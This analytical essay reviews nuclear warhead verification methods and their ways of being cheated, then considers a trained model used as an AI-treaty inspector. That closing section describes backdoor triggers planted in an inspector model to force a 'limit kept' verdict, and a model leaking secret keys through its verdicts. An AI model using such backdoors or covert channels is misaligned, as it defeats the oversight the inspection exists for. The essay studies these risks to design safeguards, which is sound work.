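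The panel considered the inspector's late choice one of the more important parts of the idea, and thought it would work with any detector sensitive enough to tell a warhead from a hoax. If the host has to prepare its equipment before it knows which item each piece will measure, the inspector gains confidence even without examining the equipment. The panel was less convinced by the name, because it thought the method was closer to template matching behind a physical information barrier than to a zero-knowledge proof in the cryptographic sense.

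A true zero-knowledge proof persuades only the person who made the random choices, since anyone else might suspect that the two sides had staged it. But treaty partners usually want a result that outsiders can trust, because other governments also need to believe it.

A more practical objection is that the inspector cannot be allowed to examine the preloads, because anyone who counted the bubbles beforehand could subtract them from the agreed total and obtain the radiograph. Marleau and Krentz-Wee, in *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol*, conclude that once the host has prepared such an instrument, nobody can authenticate it, because it physically contains secrets. The original 2012 version largely avoided this problem. The host would load pairs of detectors with identical random numbers unrelated to the warhead, and the inspector could open nine pairs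 out of ten to check that they matched. But this version needed a detector that kept only a few binary digits of its count. The group had no such device, and bubble tubes retain the whole count.

Glaser and colleagues reply that the inspector does not need to see the preload, because the reference item tests it. That works as long as the inspector chooses at random and mismatches show up clearly. The inspector can also examine the tubes after a successful test, when they contain only the agreed total, which is an advantage over an information barrier that has handled raw data. In the 2016 procedure, the inspector picks some of the used tubes, and the parties squeeze out the bubbles and expose the tubes again to a known dose. This would detect, for instance, a gel with so few working droplets that its count levelled off near the agreed total regardless of what was in the beam.

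Using detectors without electronics also removes the components that are hardest to inspect. The group noted in a 2014 conference paper that someone could sabotage a chip by altering only the impurities that make its transistors work. At the time, inspectors could reliably detect changes to a chip's metal and other structures but not to those impurities.

The rest of the equipment is more complex, because the neutron generator, the monitor that measures its output and the camera that photographs the bubbles all contain electronics. The Princeton group argues that this matters less, since none of these devices holds secret data and the inspector can study them at length. This seems right for spying but less so for deception. A rigged camera program that always reported about 5,000 bubbles would defeat the protocol. The inspector can guard against this by counting the bubbles in some tubes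 by eye, as the Princeton team did with large prints, or by photographing the tubes with a second camera. Counting by eye becomes harder at the larger totals needed to detect subtle hoaxes, since 5,000 overlapping bubbles would take a long time to count.

Temperature also matters because it changes how readily the droplets burst. If the host could warm or cool the tubes between the preload and the measurement, it could shift the totals. The Princeton team kept the tubes at 20.8 degrees Celsius, with variations of about a third of a degree.

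### Leaks from small errors and failed tests

An honest host can reveal secrets by accident. If a warhead stands slightly to one side of its expected position, one edge of each component will produce too many bubbles and the other too few, revealing the component's outline. If the generator fails to start and someone opens the tubes anyway, the inspector sees the entire preload.

Errors too small to notice in one inspection can show up in the average of many. Suppose the generator always delivers 1 percent too few neutrons. The pixel that should gain 1,800 bubbles will then average 4,982 instead of 5,000, and in a single inspection the noise of 71 hides this shortfall. But over 100 inspections the noise in the average drops to about 7, and the shortfall of 18 becomes visible. A pixel with nothing in front of it would fall short by 50, so the pattern of shortfalls would be a faint copy of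 the radiograph. An error in the host's reference measurement would cause a similar problem, because it would affect every preload in the same way.

A genuine warhead that fails only because of counting noise leaks no information, because its totals depend only on the agreed average. Systematic errors cause the leaks. Separate monitors for each side reduce the error in the dose. Both groups also suggest mixing up the tubes before counting, so that the inspector learns how many counts are wrong but not where they came from. The inspector loses some evidence this way, since a hoax tends to produce a cluster of suspicious pixels, but the simulated tests for lead did not use positions. The panel was unsure whether the spread of the mixed counts might still reveal something.

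Glaser and Goldston proposed that the host check the results first. In one scheme, both sides photograph the tubes without developing the film. The host then examines the tubes in private and, if they reveal nothing, gives them to the inspector to compare with the photographs. In the other, the two sides divide the tubes into two groups, and the host examines one group before letting the inspector read the other.

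However, a cheating host could also withhold a bad result and blame misalignment. If the inspector requires five passes but allows the host to cancel one round without penalty, a host with a hoax would succeed about 11 percent of the time instead of 3 percent, because it could lose one round and still get five passes. The parties would have to limit cancellations strictly or count every withheld result as a failure.

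Philippe, Barak and Glaser apply the same idea to an ordinary information barrier. The inspector supplies the barrier, and the host uses it on a warhead, commits itself to the result without showing it, and then takes the barrier apart. If the host finds no spyware, it releases the result. This lets the host be the last to examine the barrier in private, as it wants, but uses up one barrier per inspection. The inspector would again have to worry that the host might claim to have found spyware whenever the light was red.

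The Sandia panel also wanted to see the system reject a hoax, because a method that has only ever produced passes might not be measuring anything. But a rejection using the real preloads would expose those preloads. The panel suggested that the inspector supply an object that should fail, but left open how to share the result safely. The parties could run the same demonstration with an unclassified object and its own preloads, which would test the tubes, generator and camera together, although not on a warhead.

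Repeating measurements is also slow. A cryptographic protocol can run thousands of rounds on a computer, but the panel expected each measurement to take tens of minutes to hours and thought that more than a few tens of measurements per item would be impractical. Testing many items together helps only if one failure does not stop the whole inspection.

### The reference item must be present

The preloads and the random choice show only that the items are alike. Marleau and colleagues point out that a set of identical empty containers would pass every test. The inspector has to know that at least one of the items is a real warhead, and the panel saw no way to avoid this requirement.

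All template methods depend on a trusted reference item, but the Princeton protocol needs it more often. An instrument that stores a template can measure the reference item once and then rely on the record. In the Princeton protocol, the inspector checks the preloads against the reference item itself, so it has to be available at every inspection, possibly for years. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, call this a significant extra demand on the chain of custody. A host who opened the container undetected even once could replace the reference item with a hoax.

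Glaser and colleagues suggest that the inspector might measure the reference item only occasionally, because the possibility of a measurement should be enough to deter the host from cheating. This would save time, but the item would still have to be guarded because it must be ready whenever the inspector asks for it. The panel listed as a research question whether a similar protocol could compare today's items with the reference item as it was at the start of the treaty.

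The same random pairing could make the first choice of reference item more convincing. The panel proposed that the inspector pick several warheads from a large field of deployed missiles and test them against one another. To pass this test with dummies, the host would in practice need to put matching ones in most of the missiles, which would disarm much of its own missile force.

The method also requires firing neutrons at real warheads. Glaser and colleagues did not expect limits on the warheads' neutron exposure to be a serious constraint, but when Princeton University (2016) announced the experiment, it still listed safe use around warheads as an unresolved question. It also listed how to obtain and confirm the reference warhead, and how to keep the preloaded tubes both secret and trustworthy.

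## Physical comparison methods from MIT and Sandia

Researchers at MIT and Sandia later tried to fix two weaknesses in the Princeton protocol. Its basic image can miss a pit made of the wrong plutonium, because fast neutrons pass through different plutonium isotopes in much the same way. The MIT researchers worked mainly on this problem, using beams that interact with particular isotopes. The inspector also cannot examine the tubes once the host has preloaded them, so a group at Sandia built an instrument that works without a preloaded secret.

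### A foil of secret thickness

In *nuclear resonance fluorescence*, a nucleus absorbs a gamma ray of a specific energy and then emits one. Each isotope does this at its own set of energies. In *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) tested a method that MIT researchers had proposed two years earlier for using this effect to verify warheads.

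An accelerator produces a beam with a broad range of gamma-ray energies. As the beam crosses the warhead, each isotope removes some of the gamma rays at energies specific to that isotope. The beam then hits a foil that contains the same isotopes. The remaining gamma rays at those energies make the foil fluoresce, and detectors beside the beam count the gamma rays the foil emits. Thick lead shields the detectors from radiation coming directly from the warhead. The more uranium-238 there is in the warhead, for example, the weaker the uranium-238 signal from the foil.

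The host chooses the thickness of the foil and keeps it secret. A simplified formula for the count rate in one peak shows why this protects the warhead:

*R* = *K* × e^(−*aD*) × (1 − e^(−*bX*))

Here *D* is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, *X* is its thickness in the foil, *a* and *b* describe how strongly the materials absorb gamma rays, and *K* accounts for the beam and the detectors. The inspector measures *R* but cannot work out *D* without knowing *X*. A warhead with *aD* = 0.5 and a foil with *bX* = 1 give the same rate as a thinner warhead with *aD* = 0.2 and a thinner foil with *bX* = 0.63.

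The inspector can still compare two items, because dividing one rate by the other cancels the foil's effect. The ratio is e^(−*a*(*D*₂ − *D*₁)), which equals 1 if both items contain the same thickness of the isotope. A host that cheats therefore reveals how much of the isotope is missing, as in the Princeton protocol.

The foil has to be the same in both measurements. A host that had removed uranium from a warhead could switch to a thinner foil and bring the count rate back to the expected value. The MIT team suggests keeping the foil in joint custody between measurements.

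The host, meanwhile, worries that an inspector with enough peaks might be able to solve for both thicknesses, because uranium-238 produces several peaks, each with its own values of *a* and *b*. The proposed remedy is for the host to place *encryption plates*, slabs of warhead material of secret thickness, in the beam in front of the item. The inspector could then find only the combined thickness of the plates and the warhead.

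### Uranium and lead at MIT

The university had no warheads, so the team built stand-ins. The first reference item was 3.2 mm of depleted uranium between two plastic plates that represented high explosive. In the hoax, 5.3 mm of lead replaced the uranium, which kept the amount of heavy metal in the beam within 1 percent of the original. A second reference item had twice as much uranium. The foil was made of uranium and aluminium. The team left out the encryption plates to get a stronger signal.

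Each object took around an hour to measure. The team added up the rates in six uranium peaks, subtracted the total for the reference item, and divided the difference by its statistical uncertainty.

| Item compared with its reference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All uranium replaced with lead | 7.9 |
| Genuine item, measured the next day | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced with lead, measured again | 9.8 |
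| Double thickness, all replaced with lead | 10.7 |
| Double thickness, half replaced with lead | 4.6 |

With an alarm threshold of 3, every hoax fails and the genuine item passes. The team also mentions a threshold of 5 for parties that mainly want to avoid false alarms, but the half-lead hoax would then pass.

The genuine item's score of 1.7 came mostly from day-to-day changes in the beam. If the drift stayed the same size, measuring long enough to collect four times as many counts would double the score to 3.4, and a genuine item would fail at the lower threshold. Under a treaty, months might pass between measuring the reference item and measuring the last warhead, so inspectors would need a steadier beam or would have to repeat the reference measurement regularly.

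The experiment is good evidence that the method can distinguish metals that might look alike on an ordinary radiograph. Outside the resonance peaks, the spectra of uranium and lead were very similar, and in one pair the counts between 1 and 2 MeV differed by only 5 percent.

Real warheads are much harder to measure than the test objects. The beam crossed 11 to 17 grams of material per square centimetre in the test objects, but would cross about 50 to 200 in published warhead models. The strongest resonances of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are also two to five times weaker than those of uranium-238. By the team's figures, detecting a lead hoax in the most difficult plutonium model would take more than a year with the equipment used in 2018.

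Vavrek and colleagues propose a purpose-built facility costing about $5 million, with 200 times the beam current and ten times as many detectors. It would need 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle for a thick uranium model and about five hours for the most difficult plutonium one. Their conclusion that a facility could verify a warhead in less than an hour therefore holds for some designs but not for thick plutonium ones. The estimates also assume that the hoax material is lead. Reactor-grade plutonium would be harder to detect because it contains much of the same isotope as the plutonium in a real warhead.

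### Neutrons through a secret filter

MIT researchers next used slow neutrons, which uranium and plutonium isotopes also absorb at particular energies. The 2026 analog circuit measures the same kind of absorption.

*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) uses computer simulations to study a test that pairs a plutonium pit with a *reciprocal mask*, a block that is thicker where the pit is thinner, so that the neutron beam crosses the same total thickness everywhere. An inspector might learn that the pit holds less than 10 kg of plutonium, but this is no use to anyone who knows that about 6 kg is enough for a weapon. The simulated test could distinguish weapon-grade from reactor-grade plutonium with 100,000 neutrons, which a compact source might supply in about 12 seconds.

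Engel and Danagoulian simplified the idea for their 2019 experiment. They replaced the shaped mask with a flat filter of secret composition and used a single detector that recorded no image. The inspector measures the reference item and the candidate with the same filter and compares the two spectra. Both sides then turn the items to a random angle and repeat the comparison with a new filter. Each angle gives the inspector another equation, so the host must change the filter to add another unknown.

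The test objects were made of molybdenum and tungsten, which stood in for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The reference item was a cylinder about 5 cm wide and 3 cm long, and was 90% molybdenum. Each measurement took about five minutes at a large accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. If two spectra differ only by chance, χ² should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of energy bins compared.

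| Candidate | Angle | χ² | Degrees of freedom | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, half tungsten | 0° | 5,491 | 1,198 | Reject |
| Cylinder, nine tenths tungsten | 0° | 10,957 | 1,175 | Reject |
| Box with the right metals | 0° | 1,196 | 1,216 | Accept |
| Box with the right metals | 45° | 1,532 | 1,225 | Reject |
| Box with the right metals | 90° | 1,823 | 1,245 | Reject |
| Genuine copy | 0° | 1,140 | 1,218 | Accept |
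| Genuine copy | 45° | 1,124 | 1,224 | Accept |
| Genuine copy | 90° | 1,234 | 1,245 | Accept |

The box passed the test head-on by design, because the beam was narrower than either object and went through the same thickness of metal in both. Turning the box revealed the difference, but turning does not help with every shape. Two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii look the same from any angle if the beam passes through the centre, so the researchers also recommend random sideways shifts.

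Engel and Danagoulian do not claim that their method is zero-knowledge. The inspector sees a full spectrum of the item and filter combined, which sets an upper limit on what the item contains. In their simulations with a filter containing 1.8 kg of plutonium, the inspector could infer only that the pit's mass was between zero and well above the critical mass. An absorption line could also reveal an element the inspector did not expect. The host could prevent this by adding samples of all elements with resonances in the measured range to the filter.

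The main practical limitation is the high explosive. These neutrons travel only about 1.8 cm on average in the common explosive HMX, and a 6.5 cm layer around the pit would weaken the beam about a thousandfold, so the host has to remove the pit before the measurement. Hecla and Danagoulian propose that the host do this behind curtains, in an area that nothing can enter or leave. The host puts the pits in marked boxes, and the inspectors check the other boxes with a Geiger counter. The measurement verifies a pit, but the inspectors depend on the security of the curtained area to know that the pit came from the declared warhead.

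### A mask that cancels two items

Sandia's instrument, CONFIDANTE ("CONfirmation using a Fast-neutron Imaging Detector with Anti-image Null-positive Time Encoding"), needs no beam because it counts the neutrons that plutonium emits on its own. Marleau and Brubaker described the idea in *An Implementation of Zero Knowledge Confirmation using a Two-dimensional Time-Encoded Imaging System*. Krentz-Wee (2020) dates the idea to 2015 in *Application of Fast-neutron Time-encoded Imaging for Warhead Verification*.

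The two items stand on opposite sides of one detector, and a mask rotates around the detector. Every opening in the mask has a solid block directly opposite, so when the mask uncovers part of one item, it covers the same part of the other.

Suppose each item produces 1,000 counts a minute through an opening in the mask and 200 through a block. The detector then counts 1,200 a minute whichever item is uncovered. If the second item emits 10 percent less, the total is 1,180 when the first item is uncovered and 1,100 when the second is. The real mask has many openings, so items with different shapes also make the total vary, even if they emit the same number of neutrons. A constant rate, apart from random noise, means the items match as far as the instrument can resolve.

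Here the second item cancels the image, so the host doesn't need the preload used in the Princeton protocol, and the instrument contains no secret before the measurement. In principle, the inspector can examine the mask, detector and electronics before, during and after use.

COGNIZANT is the gamma-ray version. Warheads usually give more gamma-ray counts than neutron counts, which allows a smaller instrument. Marleau's targets were a mask weighing no more than 50 kg, a diameter of 30 to 50 cm and a measuring time of an hour or less. These targets conflict. A larger detector collects counts faster, but it needs larger openings in the mask, which blur the comparison.

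The inspector still needs a trusted reference item, but not for every measurement. If item A matches B and B matches C, later proof that A is real is also evidence that B and C are real. Inspections can therefore begin before the parties have agreed on a reference item. But small differences can add up along the chain. If each comparison allows a 2 percent difference, then after ten comparisons the last item could differ from the first by about 20 percent. Comparing many items with the same few items would be safer.

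### The inspection procedure

Marleau's October 2025 report sets out how an inspection could work:

1. The inspectors open the instrument and examine the detector, connectors, electronics, motor and mask while the host supervises.
2. Both sides run the functional test described earlier, with a neutron source kept in joint custody.
3. The host chooses a starting position for the mask and places two declared items on either side.
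4. The inspectors set two alarms on the counter, at the agreed minimum and maximum.
5. The host turns the mask to a position of its choice. The inspectors can check that it has moved.
6. The inspectors start the counter for an agreed time. They do not see the count, only whether it has set off an alarm.
7. The inspectors reset the counter, and the two sides repeat steps 5 to 7 for an agreed number of positions.

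The new procedure replaces the digital recorders and computers used in earlier tests with a simple counter. According to an earlier conference version of the work by Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2024), the instrument also needs an analog unit that separates neutrons from gamma rays, two threshold checks and a motor controller, which they assume the host would control.

The thresholds determine how often an honest host fails. Suppose the expected count is 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100 from chance. If the alarm thresholds are 9,700 and 10,300, a matching pair triggers a false alarm in about 0.3 percent of counts, or in about 5 percent of inspections that use 20 mask positions. Widening the thresholds to 9,600 and 10,400 reduces the rate per inspection to about 0.1 percent, but lets larger differences pass.

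An inspector who knows the thresholds can also estimate the warhead's neutron output, most of which comes from plutonium-240. The thresholds reveal the expected count to within a few percent, and the test in step 2 shows how sensitive the detector is. Krentz-Wee had already described CONFIDANTE as "not completely zero knowledge" because anyone operating it could see the total count rate. The new procedure hides the count, but the thresholds reveal nearly the same information.

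The fifth step is the weakest for the inspector. If the two items emit equally but have different shapes, the count rises and falls around the expected value as the mask turns. A cheating host could work out in advance which mask positions give a count near that value and use only those, so the inspector should choose the positions, or the two sides should draw them at random.

### From Livermore to Pantex

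The first CONFIDANTE prototype measured plutonium dioxide hemispheres at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) reports that the researchers knew beforehand that the hemispheres were identical, and that the instrument showed a constant rate, as expected. Krentz-Wee reports that when one hemisphere was turned by 90 degrees to create a mismatch, the rate varied as the mask rotated. The test showed that the instrument responds to differences in shape when measuring real plutonium, but it did not involve missing or substituted material.

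The second prototype had a spherical mask made of 3D-printed plastic. Marleau and Krentz-Wee, in *CONFIDANTE Demonstration Prototype Report*, had found that this shape, with a detector two inches across, should distinguish objects best. In Krentz-Wee's tests, the prototype could distinguish sources whose diameters differed by more than 5 cm. That is a coarse limit, more than a quarter of the width of the British Test Object that the Princeton group simulated.

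Later tests used two radioactive sources of equal strength, each moving in a circle so that on average it looked like a ring. Both rings had a radius of 5, 10 or 15 cm in matching pairs, while the second ring's radius was 2 cm larger in mismatched pairs. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) report twenty trials in which the alarm rates for mismatched pairs agreed with their model's predictions within the uncertainties. They consider these rates high enough to encourage compliance with a treaty, but this does not mean that every hoax would fail. Twenty trials also leave the true alarm rate uncertain. If alarms sounded in ten of them, for instance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent.

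In the week of 25 August 2025, the team took both instruments to Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. Pantex offered five "nuclear explosive-like assemblies", which contained the nuclear part of a weapon design without the high explosive or electrical components. The team measured two of them. Marleau reports that the team demonstrated both a match and a mismatch using each of three types of radiation: fast neutrons, gamma rays in a range typical of plutonium (300 to 475 keV), and gamma rays in a range typical of uranium (700 to 3,000 keV).

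This is the most realistic test of any of these comparison methods so far, but the match was probably not between two separate objects. The team had planned to measure one assembly twice and combine the data as if there had been two if it could not get an identical pair. It very likely did so, because it had only two assemblies and also needed to demonstrate a mismatch. An object compared with itself has no differences in age or manufacture, so the test cannot show how often two real warheads of the same type would fail to match. The final report gives no error rates.

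### What stays hidden from the inspector

Marleau argues that the Princeton and MIT designs still contain an information barrier. They protect the result with physical parts instead of electronics, but the inspector may not examine those parts (Princeton's preloaded tubes and MIT's secret foils). In his view, this makes both the hardware and the measurement harder to authenticate.

The MIT team had answered part of this objection in 2018. The inspector can see from the peaks in the spectrum which isotopes the foil contains, and joint custody should prevent the host from changing the foil. If the host uses encryption plates, the foil's thickness no longer has to be secret and the inspector can examine it fully. But the plates then have to be secret, so there is still a hidden component, now on the other side of the warhead. The team also argues that a barrier based on the laws of physics is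 much harder to tamper with than one made of electronics or software. This argument is stronger, because a metal slab is far simpler than a computer and cannot recognise a hoax item. However, a sealed box of plates could conceal a small motor that changed their thickness.

| Design | Hidden from the inspector | What the inspector sees | How a host might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton bubble tubes | Preloads | Final bubble counts | Replace the reference item |
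| MIT fluorescence | Foil or encryption plates | Full gamma-ray spectrum | Change the foil or plates between measurements |
| MIT neutron resonance | Filter | Full neutron spectrum | Move material from the pit to the filter |
| Sandia rotating mask | Counts during the comparison | The instrument and its alarms | Choose favourable mask positions, or imitate the neutron source |

Sandia's design also has a barrier, though a much smaller one. Marleau writes that the inspector might be able to watch the data as they come in, but his own procedure hides the counts, for good reason. When the edge of an opening crosses the detector's view, some neutrons pass through only part of the mask, and the total changes slightly even for identical items. This effect is small in a short measurement, but Marleau warns that data saved from many repeated measurements could reveal design information, because averaging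 removes the random noise, as it does with bubble counts.

Misaligned items could reveal outlines here too, and Marleau suggested in R&D World that the instrument reduce the data to a single number from which nobody can reconstruct them. The two alarms do something similar. The host has to be sure that the counter stores nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that the alarms work. Both things are much easier to check on a simple counter than on a computer, and the inspectors can set off the alarms themselves with the test source.

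Vavrek and colleagues at MIT point out that Sandia had not shown CONFIDANTE could resist a hoax made from another neutron source of similar shape and strength. Krentz-Wee concedes that neutrons from different fission sources are hard to tell apart. This let her use californium-252 in place of plutonium in the laboratory, and a host could make the same substitution in a hoax. She recommends using neutron and gamma-ray instruments together, as the Pantex measurements did. With that combination, a hoax would have to match both a warhead's neutrons and its gamma rays in two energy ranges. That would be difficult, but nobody has reported testing such a hoax.

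### Measuring what an inspector learns

All these designs leak some information, and their supporters describe the leaks in different terms. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) proposes comparing the leaks by how much closer an inspection brings the inspector to the truth.

The inspector starts with a probability for each possible value of a secret, such as the mass of plutonium, and updates these probabilities after seeing the data. For a single warhead, the amount learned in bits is:

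learning = log₂(probability of the true value afterwards / probability of the true value before)

Suppose there are eight equally likely masses. If the inspector considers the true one 50 percent likely after the inspection, the result is log₂(0.5/0.125), or 2 bits. If misleading data instead lower the inspector's probability for the true mass to one in sixteen, the result is minus 1 bit.

*Entropy*, the usual metric in information theory, measures how uncertain someone is. An inspector who became sure of the wrong answer would therefore count as having learned a great deal, even though the error would benefit the host.

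Macdonald and Kemp simulated 10,000 warheads, each with one secret number, and an inspector who took up to 100 noisy measurements of each. Their measure of how much the inspector learned had a correlation of 0.88 with the accuracy of the inspector's best guess, compared with 0.45 for entropy. They then disguised the data by adding a random amount that only the host knew, much as a secret foil does. The inspector grew more certain with each measurement but ended up wrong by 9.5 on average, for a secret that averaged about 40. Measured by entropy, the inspector had learned something, but the new measure fell in almost every case.

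The host should not rely on the inspector being misled in this way, because the simulated inspector used the wrong formula to interpret the disguised data. A better-informed inspector might have stayed uncertain or found the right answer.

The average amount an inspector learns over many warheads has two parts. Macdonald and Kemp call the first *natural learning*. It depends on how closely the data follow the secret, and the host can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector. The second, *corrective learning*, depends on how wrong the inspector's expectations were, which the host can only guess. Corrective learning is never negative, so the average leak is at least the natural learning, but in general it has no maximum. The minimum applies only if the inspector knows exactly how the measurement works. If the measurement uses a secret foil or filter, the inspector does not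 know this, and a third term, which can be large, has to be subtracted.

The measure also applies to Sandia's alarm thresholds. If an inspector initially thought every expected count from 5,000 to 15,000 was equally likely, alarms at 9,700 and 10,300 would narrow the range from 10,000 to 600, revealing about 4 bits before anyone had measured the warhead. Whether this matters depends on what else the inspector knows and how much the host minds revealing its warheads' neutron output. Macdonald and Kemp let the host weight each secret separately, and expect it to keep the weights secret because they would show which secrets it values most.

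## Which safeguards work for a trained model acting as inspector

Every instrument described so far uses a rule that both sides can write down, such as a mass threshold or a χ² formula. A *learned inspector* is instead a trained machine-learning model that examines one party's private data and reports only whether that party has broken agreed rules. A computer, not a person, produces its decision rule by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called *weights*, until the model gives the right answers on a set of examples. Chinese researchers have proposed such a model for checking warheads. Another could check agreements on AI, where the private data would be a laboratory's records.

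### A laboratory's training logs

Suppose two states agree that no laboratory may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train an AI model without telling the other side. For each training run, a laboratory's logs record how many chips it used and for how long, along with the data, the settings and the engineers' notes. The laboratory won't show the logs to foreigners, because a competitor could learn its methods. Instead, a language model reads the logs on a sealed computer and displays either "limit kept" or "limit broken".

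The inspector's job needs some judgement. A laboratory could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and later continue from the same weights with another 5 × 10²⁵. Each run is within the limit, but together they exceed it. If the engineers' notes mention where the second run started, a good language model would probably detect that it continued the first.

The laboratory and its government are the host, and the foreign government is the inspector. Despite its name, the learned inspector serves as the instrument.

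| Warhead inspection | Log inspection |
|---|---|
| Secret weapon design | Secret training methods |
| Radiation from the item | Text and figures in the logs |
| Information barrier | The model and the computer it runs on |
| Hoax item | Falsified log |
| Trigger that responds to a date or an isotope | Trigger that responds to a phrase |

Both concerns about warhead verification equipment also apply to a trained model. If the laboratory supplies the model, the foreign government has to worry about a hidden trigger. For example, the laboratory might have trained the model to answer "limit kept" whenever a log contains a certain harmless-looking run name. If the foreign government supplies the model, the laboratory has to worry that it stores what it reads or hides information in its answers.

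Even an honest model can assess only the information it is given. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the verification of large-scale AI into four tasks. Inspectors have to check that the host did the computing it declared, that the declared computing followed the rules, that known data centres did no other computing, and that no hidden data centres exist. A model that reads logs performs only the second task.

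A falsified log is easier to make than a hoax warhead, which has to emit the right radiation. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces to distinguish permitted from prohibited computation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests a partial remedy in chips that keep a tamper-evident log of their own activity, though the inspector would then have to trust the chips.

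### A neural network that judges warheads

In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing propose using a trained network to judge whether a warhead is genuine. They want to avoid using a reference item because, they argue, the inspector cannot be sure it is real and it may leak secrets of its own.

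In the computer simulations, an americium-lithium source fires neutrons at the item. Most of these neutrons have too little energy to split much uranium-238, but they readily split uranium-235. The neutrons from these fissions pass through a polyethylene wall 10 cm thick and reach an array of 1,024 bubble detectors, similar to Princeton's. The host fills 60 percent of the wall's 400 holes with polyethylene rods in a secret random pattern. The detector counts clearly show a round object when the wall is absent, but with the wall in place they form an irregular pattern that changes whenever the host rearranges the rods.

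The network takes the counts as input and outputs 1 for a genuine item or 0 for a fake. To train it, the researchers simulated many items behind many walls and labelled each result. One genuine item was a published, simplified warhead model with 12 kg of uranium enriched to 96.3 percent. The fakes included a version enriched to 49 percent and another with 4 kg of uranium missing.

The host first declares its material. Both sides then jointly run the simulations, train the network and seal the finished program. They also prepare numbered rods and detectors, and the inspector chooses among them at random. The host builds the wall, the inspector starts the neutron source, and the program evaluates the detector counts.

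The researchers also tested the network on loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead, and wanted it to accept them. They believe this shows that the verdict does not depend on the secret design. But the method also shares the main weakness of attribute checks, because a host could present loose weapon-grade uranium and keep the warhead.

Lyu and colleagues claim good accuracy but give no error rate, and all their evidence comes from simulations. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the project had completed only its first step.

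The paper compares repeated tests with an illustration of zero-knowledge proof in which someone proves that they can open a locked door inside a ring-shaped cave. A cheat who cannot open it has a one in two chance of passing each round, and therefore a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing 16 rounds. These odds do not apply to the network, because each round in the cave depends on a new random choice, whereas a hoax that fools the network behind one wall may well fool it behind the next.

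The host also controls the wall. The method works because walls with the same share of filled holes weaken the signal by about the same amount. If the host left out some of the 240 rods, more neutrons would get through and could make up for missing uranium. The inspector could check for this by weighing the wall, but the host might still be able to raise the count by leaving holes open where most of the neutrons pass.

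The researchers object to information barriers partly because each side must trust that the other has hidden no backdoor in the electronics. Their detectors contain no electronics, but the network raises the same problem, and the paper does not discuss how either side could rig it. Joint training gives some protection, but it may create a risk for the host. If the training examples include the host's real designs, the weights could retain traces of them, and the inspector would have helped produce those weights.

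### What a two-word answer can leak

Restricting what an inspector can output protects the host's secrets in much the same way for a trained model as for a warhead detector. Baker and colleagues recommend this restriction for tests on AI models, because a program that can only output "pass" or "fail" can leak very little secret information.

A hidden function in the trained model could leak a small amount of information through its verdicts. At one verdict a day, it could send a 128-bit encryption key found in the logs in about four months. But roughly half the verdicts would have to be "limit broken", and a laboratory that had kept the limit would know that these were false. A single false alarm on a chosen day would be harder to notice. Choosing one day out of 128 can convey 7 bits, so even rare false alarms could leak a little. As with a detector, the verdict should also always appear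 after the same interval, so that its timing carries no information.

This safeguard prevents a language model from explaining its verdict. An explanation would be useful in a dispute, but a paragraph of text is long enough to contain secret information.

### Billions of weights

People understand every one of the 4,237 transistors in the Apple IIe's 6502 processor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which are modest by current standards. A person looking at one weight per second would need more than 220 years to get through 7 billion.

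Interpreting a trained model is a greater difficulty than the time needed to inspect it. A transistor has a definite function in a circuit, but a single weight means almost nothing alone, because the model's behaviour depends on how huge numbers of weights combine. Researchers are trying to translate networks into concepts people can understand, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), these methods do not yet provide conclusive evidence that all AI experts would accept.

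Some backdoors may also be impossible to find, even with better tools. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some backdoors in trained models cannot feasibly be detected. Its strongest result, which holds even when the examiner can see every weight, covers fairly simple kinds of network. It does not establish that such backdoors are possible in a large language model, but it means nobody can promise in general that an examination will find a backdoor.

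Functional tests are no substitute because, as with detectors, they miss any trigger the tester does not happen to set off. Text makes this worse because there are so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word phrases, and testing a million a second would take about three million years.

### Sampling for chips and hashes for weights

Random selection is useful only when supposedly identical objects may differ, as two detectors can. Comparing hashes shows within seconds whether two copies of a model's weights are identical. If they are, any trigger the host has planted is in every copy, so choosing a copy at random doesn't avoid it.

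For the same reason, the inspector does not need to run a long series of before-and-after tests on the weights. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the weights file since both sides agreed on it, but not that the file was sound when they agreed. Someone also has to calculate the hash on a computer the inspector trusts.

Sampling still helps with the computer, because it is a physical object. Baker applies sampling to AI chips, with inspectors choosing chips by serial number and checking them for tampering. He assumes that the world has 2.5 billion chips and that a state would have to misuse 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a serious violation. To have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one misused chip, inspectors would have to examine 580,000 chips a year if 10,000 were misused, or 58,000 if 100,000 were. For comparison, he roughly estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about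 140,000 items a year in their inventories of nuclear sites.

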